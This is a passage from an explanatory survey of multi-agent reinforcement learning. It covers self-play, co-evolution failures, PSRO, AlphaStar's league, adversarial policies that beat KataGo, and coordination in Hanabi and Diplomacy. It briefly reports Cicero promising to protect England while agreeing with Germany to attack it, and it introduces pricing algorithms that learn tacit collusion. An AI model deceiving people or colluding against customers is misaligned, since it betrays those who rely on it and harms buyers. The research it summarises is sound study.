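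"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares three groups of agents on five new tasks: agents that had already learned hide-and-seek, agents that had learned through curiosity, and agents that started from scratch. All three groups received the same training on the new tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Keep track of how many objects have gone left or right | Slightly worse than the curious agent |
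| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes onto marked spots | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around an object | Same final score, but learned slightly more slowly |

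The agents had built shelters around themselves over millions of games, but this gave them no advantage on the last task, where they had to build one around something else. OpenAI thought the agents had learned to move boxes precisely, but that this skill was too entangled with the rest of the game for brief retraining to separate it. It expected skills to become more reusable if agents had to use them in more varied situations.

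Other experiments have found better transfer, though to tasks closer to the original. Bansal and colleagues placed a humanoid sumo wrestler alone in an arena and hit it with simulated gusts of wind, which it had never experienced. At the weakest force tested, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent lasted 179. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. But resisting a push is a large part of sumo, and the walker had never had a reason to practise it.

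The best real-world evidence comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded simulated drones for winning races, without prescribing how they should fly. The drones learned to fly at their hardware's limits, overtake and block. On real drones, the resulting policies worked more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress along the course. Both methods used the same simulator, random variation and hardware, so the difference probably came from the competition, the simpler reward or both. The drones also coped to some extent with opponents they had not met in training. The experiment shows that such training can make a skill more robust, but it tested only racing, so it doesn't show whether the skill would help with a different task.

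### Varying the games as well as the opponents

If agents learn skills too closely tied to one game, an obvious remedy is to train them on many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind did this with XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them.

A goal in XLand is a logical combination of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. In the XLand version of hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. An agent receives a point for every step on which its goal is met, up to 900 points. It is given its own goal but not the other players' goals. The conditions combine into more than 10³⁷ two-player games, some competitive, some cooperative and some in between.

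Most of these games would teach a given agent nothing, so the program tested each one before using it. It kept a game if the agent rarely scored highly but usually did better than random actions, and if random actions could not get a good score. As the agent improved, different games passed the test. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents this way. The best agent from each generation helped teach the next generation and joined the pool of players that generation trained with.

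The final agent scored at least one point on 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on. The rest were impossible even for a human player, for example because they required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent pick something up. The training games did not include hide-and-seek, but the agent became steadily better at both roles as training went on. As a hider, it often ran up a ramp and stayed on the far side of the platform, so that the seeker had to go around. It had some relevant practice, since other games had required it to keep a player in view.

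Stooke and colleagues also gave the final agent about 30 minutes of extra training on tasks they had designed by hand. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum possible. An agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. Earlier training helped this agent far more than it helped the hide-and-seek agents, which fits OpenAI's expectation that variety would make skills more reusable. But the two experiments used different worlds, tasks and training methods, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

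It is also unclear how much of XLand's success came from competition. When Stooke and colleagues stopped the program from choosing suitable games, the agent's performance on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%. They also tested removing several other parts of the system, but never the other players. The agents might have learned many of the same skills by playing a well-chosen series of games alone.

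Even with so many games, the training worlds shaped what the agent could do. In one test, the agent had to reach an object on an upper floor without a ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw things around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up. It may have been looking for a way up or just have learned to move things around when it was stuck. The agent failed on tasks that required several ramps. Its training worlds had also never contained a place with no way out, and when a chasm lay between the agent and its target, it fell in and couldn't get out.

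## When does co-evolution stall, circle or leave blind spots?

In hide-and-seek, each team's new skill pushed the other to try something new. But two learners can also cycle through the same few policies without either improving. The usual cause is cyclic dominance, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

### Two ways to learn rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each new version is a best response to the version before it. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, version 4 plays rock again, and the cycle repeats. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but version 100 is the same policy as version 1.

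Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, makes each new version a best response to the average of all earlier ones. If the earlier versions played rock r times, paper p times and scissors s times, a learner that played each of them once would earn s − p points with rock, r − s with paper and p − r with scissors. The learner picks the move that earns the most points. In the table, it breaks ties by switching to the tied move it did not play last.

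| Round | Best response to the latest version | Best response to the average | Running count for the average (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | 2, 2, 3 |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | 3, 2, 3 |
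| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 4, 2, 3 |

After 99 rounds the count is 34, 32 and 33, so the average is approaching one third each, which is the equilibrium.

The simple cycle in the second column also plays each move a third of the time, but only because this game is symmetrical. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Countering only the latest version still leads to playing each move a third of the time, and an opponent that always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per game against that mix. Fictitious play converges to the equilibrium.

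Only the average converges, though. In any round the learner still picks a single move, which the right opponent can beat. To avoid this, it has to draw its move at random from its whole history, which is one reason later methods keep a pool of old policies instead of only the newest network.

### What a rating hides

Researchers often track progress with Elo ratings, which give each player one number. The predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

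P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively and meet equally often, each wins half its decisive games. All three therefore get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every match, even though every match has a certain winner. Choosing different ratings wouldn't help. If scissors is rated above paper and paper above rock, then scissors is also rated above rock, even though rock beats scissors.

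A rating can even show progress where there is none. Suppose the cycle is milder, so that each version beats the previous one 76% of the time, which is a lead of 200 points. If each version is rated only against its predecessor, version 4 will be rated 600 points above version 1, although they are the same policy. Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. If most of them play scissors, the rock player will rank at the top and the paper player near the bottom, even though paper beats rock.

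*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that most real games mix a transitive part, where better players beat worse ones, with a cyclic part, and that Elo assumes the transitive part is substantial. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games where cycles occur in practice. To represent cycles, researchers can give each player several numbers instead of one, or keep the full table of who beats whom.

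### Forgetting, lost signal and mediocre play

Researchers in evolutionary computing, which improves programs through selection and random variation, ran into these problems well before deep learning. In a landmark 1990 experiment, Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim is to sort any list in as few steps as possible.

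Hillis evolved sorting networks for lists of 16 numbers. Checking one network completely means running it on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of zeros and ones. Testing it on a sample takes much less computation, but a network can evolve to sort the lists in a fixed sample and fail on others. Hillis therefore let the test lists evolve too, as "parasites" that scored well when networks failed to sort them. Once most networks could sort the current lists, selection favored lists that exposed the remaining faults. This produced better networks than evolution without parasites.

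Co-evolution can go wrong in several ways, most of which *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) defines. One is forgetting. When sorting networks co-evolve with the lists they sort, a certain kind of list may die out. The ability to sort it then no longer benefits a network, and random changes may remove that ability. Another is overspecialisation, where one side learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest.

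A third failure is disengagement. If the parasites become so hard that every network fails every test, or so easy that every network passes, all the networks have the same score and selection cannot favor the better ones. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes a dominant population as an "unhittable target" for its competitors. It also describes a fourth failure, the mediocre stable state, in which both populations keep rotating through a small set of solutions. Neither population gets better, though the changing lead can make this look like an arms race.

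In the 1990s Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed three remedies, all of which change how individuals are tested:

- Competitive fitness sharing gives more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. An opponent that N individuals beat is worth 1/N to each of them. If nine networks can sort list X and only one can sort list Y, sorting X earns 0.11 and sorting Y earns 1. A network with a rare ability can then survive even if it is otherwise poor.
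- Shared sampling picks a varied set of opponents for testing, so that between them they challenge as many individuals as possible.
- The hall of fame keeps the best individual from each past generation and tests new ones against a sample of them, which makes forgetting costly.

"Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution" describes an attempt to restore the lost signal by rewarding individuals whose opponents got widely varying scores. It failed because such individuals usually posed little challenge. In 2019, "Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution" concluded that experiments in competitive co-evolution had not yet shown long-term global progress. AlphaZero had already gone from random play to superhuman chess by then, so this conclusion fits evolved populations better than self-play in board games. It doesn't explain why progress is so much easier to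 sustain in some games than in others.

### Policy-space response oracles

Rosin and Belew chose opponents by rules of thumb. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, calculate which opponents matter from the results so far. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the following loop:

1. Start with a pool containing one policy for each player, usually one that acts at random.
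2. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in its own right, in which a "move" is the choice of a policy from the pool. Calculate how often to use each policy, for instance by finding the Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the pool in those proportions.
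5. Add the new policy to the pool and go back to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so the learner no longer faces a moving target and any ordinary reinforcement learning method will do.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so the loop adds paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the loop adds scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture on average, so the loop stops after adding two policies. Weighting the pool differently in step 3 gives older methods as special cases. Putting all the weight on the latest policy brings back the endless cycle, and weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play.

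In larger games, both the table and the training become a problem. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. Step 4 also finds only an approximate best response, so if reinforcement learning misses a weakness in the pool, the loop continues without accounting for it. Researchers are still working on variants, such as the one in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

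### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a good test for such methods. Players build an economy and an army in real time, choose one of three races with different units, and see only part of the map. A player who spends everything on the economy may lose to an early attack, an early attack may fail against a solid defence, and a player who builds a solid defence may fall behind one who spends more on the economy.

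DeepMind's AlphaStar handled this with league training, which means training against a varied pool of past and specialised opponents instead of only the latest one. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league that combines human games with games between agents. Every agent begins as a network trained to imitate human players. From time to time, each adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), the three kinds of agent differ in whom they play:

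| Agent | Opponents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents, one per race | Themselves and all frozen players | Become the final players |
| Main exploiters | The main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | All frozen players | Find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

An exploiter needs only one trick that beats the main agent and does not have to be a good all-round player. Its frozen copy stays in the league, so the main agent has to learn to counter the trick. Exploiters can then restart from the original human-imitating network and may find a different trick.

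The main agents play more often against the frozen players they find harder to beat. If an agent wins a share x of its games against an opponent, it picks that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p sets how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. Take p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games go to each. If the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, x falls and it plays that opponent more often. Struggling agents instead use the weight x(1 − x), which is highest for opponents they beat half the time, because losing every game provides little training signal.

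AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. It also required enormous computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to build a similar league with less hardware, generated training data at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

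### Why a pool helps: the spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of why these pools help and why some programs manage without them. They picture the possible policies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and the width at each height represents how many policies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few policies lose to everybody. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of play each have a counter, and narrows again near the tip, where skill matters more than style.

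The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. In their construction, each policy has its own number and signals it through the order in which it places stones on its half of the board. Once both players know each other's number, they look up the loser in a shared table, and that player resigns. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the policies. Each half of the board has 180 points, which allows 180! orders, more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that no training method could realistically work through all the cycles one by one.

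Training against a pool of policies can stop a learner from going in circles. Suppose a game has a layer of three policies, rock, paper and scissors, and above it a champion that beats all three. A learner that only has to beat its latest version can keep circling through the first three without finding the champion. If the pool holds all three and the next version must beat every one of them, the next version has to be the champion. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in games made of such layers, progress is guaranteed if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to climb through.

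On this account, a program that starts out more skilled needs a smaller pool of opponents. AlphaStar started out more skilled because it first learned to imitate human players. AlphaZero's tree search has a similar effect, which may be why AlphaZero could improve by playing only the latest version of itself.

To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by running standard search programs at different depths, with some instructed to lose. They then ran a simple learning process that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a pool with the weakest player that could beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, but pools above a critical size reached the strongest players in almost all the real games. This didn't happen in some artificial games. In the Disc game, pools of every size kept cycling. In Blotto, where players divide a force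 among several battlefields, the number of policies a good player must mix keeps growing with skill.

The sampled players were all designed either to play well or to lose. None were designed to exploit one particular opponent, so the tip of a real game could contain more cycles than the sample showed.

### How to beat KataGo without being good at Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and far surpasses the best human players. If cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were rare among strong Go players, any program that regularly beats KataGo should be excellent at Go.

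Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its tree search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running KataGo's network on any chosen position, but they did not use its weights. The adversary would have lost every game at first, so they started it against an early version of KataGo without search and moved to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

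The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

When they repeated the training against this protected version, the second adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows the adversary's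 results against KataGo without the extra passing rule.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players even at 4,096 simulations per move. More search reduces the weakness but is not a practical way to eliminate it, because ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

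One member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks on several other leading Go programs. The weakness was already known to some extent. KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalled in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, on a Go forum, that it first came to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that other programs shared it.

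### Why self-play left the gap open

A player's exploitability is how much it loses to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against policy σ, and let v be the score that perfect play would guarantee. Then

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ)

The minimum is taken over every possible opponent. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and the game is even, then v = 0.5. Every policy scores 0.5 against a copy of itself, so that score doesn't measure exploitability. KataGo with 4,096 simulations scores 0.027 against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.473, and higher if a better attack exists.

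Testing a policy against a league measures its worst result against the league's members instead of against all possible opponents. The test can reveal only weaknesses that some member exploits, so a policy can beat every member and still lose to an opponent outside the league.

Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play, such as fictitious play, provably converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The proof assumes that each step finds a true best response. Real training only improves a network on the positions that its own games reach. If neither copy of KataGo tries to capture large rings, misjudging them does not lose games, so training does not correct the error. More self-play can make KataGo stronger in ordinary games without ever reaching those positions.

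The adversary, KataGo and a human amateur therefore form a cycle at a level of play where the spinning-top account predicts that cycles should be rare. The account may still describe the policies that normal training produces, but we can't rely on it when opponents are looking for a weakness.

### Attempts to close it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. But after the adversary was trained further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, again by capturing rings.

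In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included many more ring positions. For the second, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

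| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used rings, but another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations, a setting at which the network is already superhuman.

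The defences made attacks harder, and attackers won less often when the defended programs searched more. But according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack on the December 2023 network still wins games when KataGo searches far more than it needs to for superhuman play. Nine rounds of training produced a program that could beat all the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then used less than 5% of the defender's computation to train a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. During the nine rounds, each attacker had continued from the previous one. Letting attackers start afresh, as AlphaStar's exploiters could, might have produced more varied attacks, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this. They could not easily have run many more rounds, since finding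 attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

The cause of the weakness is still uncertain. Because the vision transformer was also vulnerable to rings, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since playing an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may discourage exploration. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, training both on human games instead of by self-play. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, the mixed network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. If a network trained on human games also misjudges rings, the cause may be that large rings are rare in any ordinary collection of games. The improvement is encouraging, but these were known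 attacks, and KataGo's earlier defences had also worked until someone trained a new attacker.

Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash, which has found approximate equilibria in the board game Stratego. Both aim at an equilibrium more directly than AlphaZero's loop does, but nobody knows whether they would find the ring attack with a practical amount of compute.

KataGo has since adopted its own transformer design. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new design misreads complicated fights less often. That is a gain in ordinary strength, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that it also closes the gap.

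In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, came from behind to beat KataGo 2–1, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. It describes Shin protecting that lead in the second game with careful, conventional play. The match is evidence about how far KataGo is ahead of people in ordinary Go, and much weaker evidence about how exploitable it is.

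Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, claimed on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He offered no new test games, but his description fits what Pelrine had done. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness at the time.

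## What changes when agents must also cooperate?

Two people carrying a table through a doorway do well only if they coordinate their movements. Many situations require some coordination of this kind, such as a team sport or a market where all the shops want prices to stay high. Agents can still train by self-play here, and they usually learn to score well with each other. But there is no longer a theoretical guarantee that their policies will work with anyone else, or that the agents will settle on an outcome that is good even for themselves.

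### Why the zero-sum guarantee disappears

In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same average result, and the two players are still in equilibrium if they take their policies from different equilibria. It therefore makes no difference which equilibrium self-play finds. Neither property holds in general once the players' interests overlap.

In Stag Hunt, a standard example, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The table shows the payoffs used in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), with the row player's payoff listed first.

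| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which both players make the same choice. Both hunt stag and earn 4 each, or both hunt hare and earn 1 each. A player who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare gets nothing, and the partner gets 3. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Stag is better only when p is above one half, so two learners that start out unreliable can push each other toward hunting hare. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on a repeated Stag Hunt, and 90% of the runs ended with both hunting hare.

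Repeating a game can add equilibria. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium, as in the one-off game. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, cooperating forever yields 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and defecting forever yields 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more, so mutual tit-for-tat is then an equilibrium too. Nothing in self-play favors this better equilibrium over constant defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that independent learners reliably end up defecting.

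With more than two players, a fixed total payoff does not restore the guarantee, because two players can gain together at a third's expense. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) identifies some multiplayer games where strategies learned through self-play carry over to new opponents. Roughly, these games can nearly be split into separate two-player contests, each with a fixed total payoff.

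### Fighting over apples

Leibo and colleagues studied a social dilemma that plays out over many steps. In their game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and get 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so their only benefit is that the shooter can then collect apples without competition.

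Each agent trained its own small neural network and treated the other agent as part of the environment. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million steps, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. The agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and much less often when apples were plentiful. If an agent's use of the beam changed during training, it almost always increased.

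Leibo and colleagues tested whether these worlds contained a dilemma by matching aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recording the payoffs. Most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival gets none. An agent therefore does better by being aggressive, whether its rival is peaceful or not.

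The effect of the agents' ability depended on the game. Larger networks produced more aggression in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are near when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues argue that extra capacity helps an agent learn the more complicated policy. In Gathering that policy is hostile, because aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples. In Wolfpack it is cooperative, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would dominate in a large model.

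One remedy is to give agents a stake in each other's success, as OpenAI Five did with its "team spirit" setting. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gave 64 agents different artificial genotypes of six genes and had them play Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other. When each agent learned from its own payoff, all of them defected. The paper then added the other player's payoff to each agent's reward, multiplied by h, the share of genes the two had in common. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, it increases the agent's reward when h · b > c. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent should cooperate with those that share at least four of its six genes. The agents learned approximately this rule. However, this remedy requires someone to control every agent's reward, which rival companies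 are unlikely to allow.

### Conventions that strangers don't share

Even agents with identical interests may fail to cooperate if they trained apart. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the 1-point levers. But another pair will probably settle on a different one, in which case an agent from the first pair would score nothing when playing with an agent from the second. Two strangers who reason about the game should both pick the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

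Other-play trains agents to make that kind of choice. It takes a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that change nothing important, such as swapping two 1-point levers. In training, the partner's policy goes through a random relabelling φ, and the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

J is the team's score, and π¹ and π² are the parts of the policy that the two players use. There are nine 1-point levers. If the policy picks a particular one of them, relabelling makes the partner's choice random among the nine, so the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. Relabelling doesn't move the 0.9 lever, so a policy that picks it scores 0.9.

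Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints about color or number. A team can score much more if it agrees that certain hints carry extra meanings. In one failed pairing, an agent gave a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

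The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The table shows the average scores. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training | With its training partner | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
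| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The two kinds of agent score almost the same with their training partners, so those scores don't predict how well each will play with a stranger. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The trial was small, but the players did better with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

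Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on a known symmetry. An agent can still decide that a hint of any color means "play your fifth card", because that rule works even when the colors are swapped. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further by training an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they followed a fixed simple policy, so that hints carry no private meanings. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 with new ones. The basic version of off-belief learning scored 20.52 with its own partners, about three and a half points lower than other-play, but its score barely dropped with new partners, to 20.41.

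The same pattern appears in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents worked well with each other but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play worked better with people than the self-play agents did.

Another solution is to write the conventions down. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language-model agents write programs that play Hanabi with independently written programs. All the agents receive the same description of the H-group Level 1 conventions. They are instructed to aim for a high score with other programs and to use self-play scores only as a check on basic competence. This is an easier problem than the one Hu and colleagues set, because the partners have agreed on conventions in advance, but people who play together often do that too.

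### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy combines shared conventions with rivalry. Seven players compete for control of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. A unit usually needs support from other units to advance, so players need allies, but any ally may turn on them. In 2021 researchers at Meta trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. In the full game, its style of play was incompatible with that of agents initially trained on human data. The researchers later reported that agents trained purely by self-play did poorly in games with several humans, because they did not learn what human allies would expect.

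Their remedy was to keep the policy close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives each action a a probability τ(a). The agent then maximises its expected payoff minus λ · KL(π‖τ), where the KL divergence measures how far its policy π has moved from human play. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of an action, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more, the agent plays B about 23% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with λ = 0.02. Raising λ makes the agent better at predicting what people will do but weakens its play. In 2022, two versions of Diplodocus, an agent trained this way, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and no messaging. Both scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games.

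Later that year, Meta's Cicero played the full game, including messages between players. It combined similar planning with a language model trained on conversations from online games. The planner predicted everyone's moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model wrote messages to match. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. The result depended on a large record of human games, so it shows how to adapt self-play to human partners when such a record exists.

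A plan to cooperate with one player can include misleading another. Meta tried to make Cicero's messages honest, but in a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England.

### Algorithms that keep prices high

When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Tacit collusion is particularly hard for regulators to address because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would arrive at tacit collusion on their own.

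Two simulated firms repeatedly set prices at the same time, choosing from 15 levels. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price. A state s is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. After charging price a and moving to state s′, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

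The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and gradually experimented less. A session ended when neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

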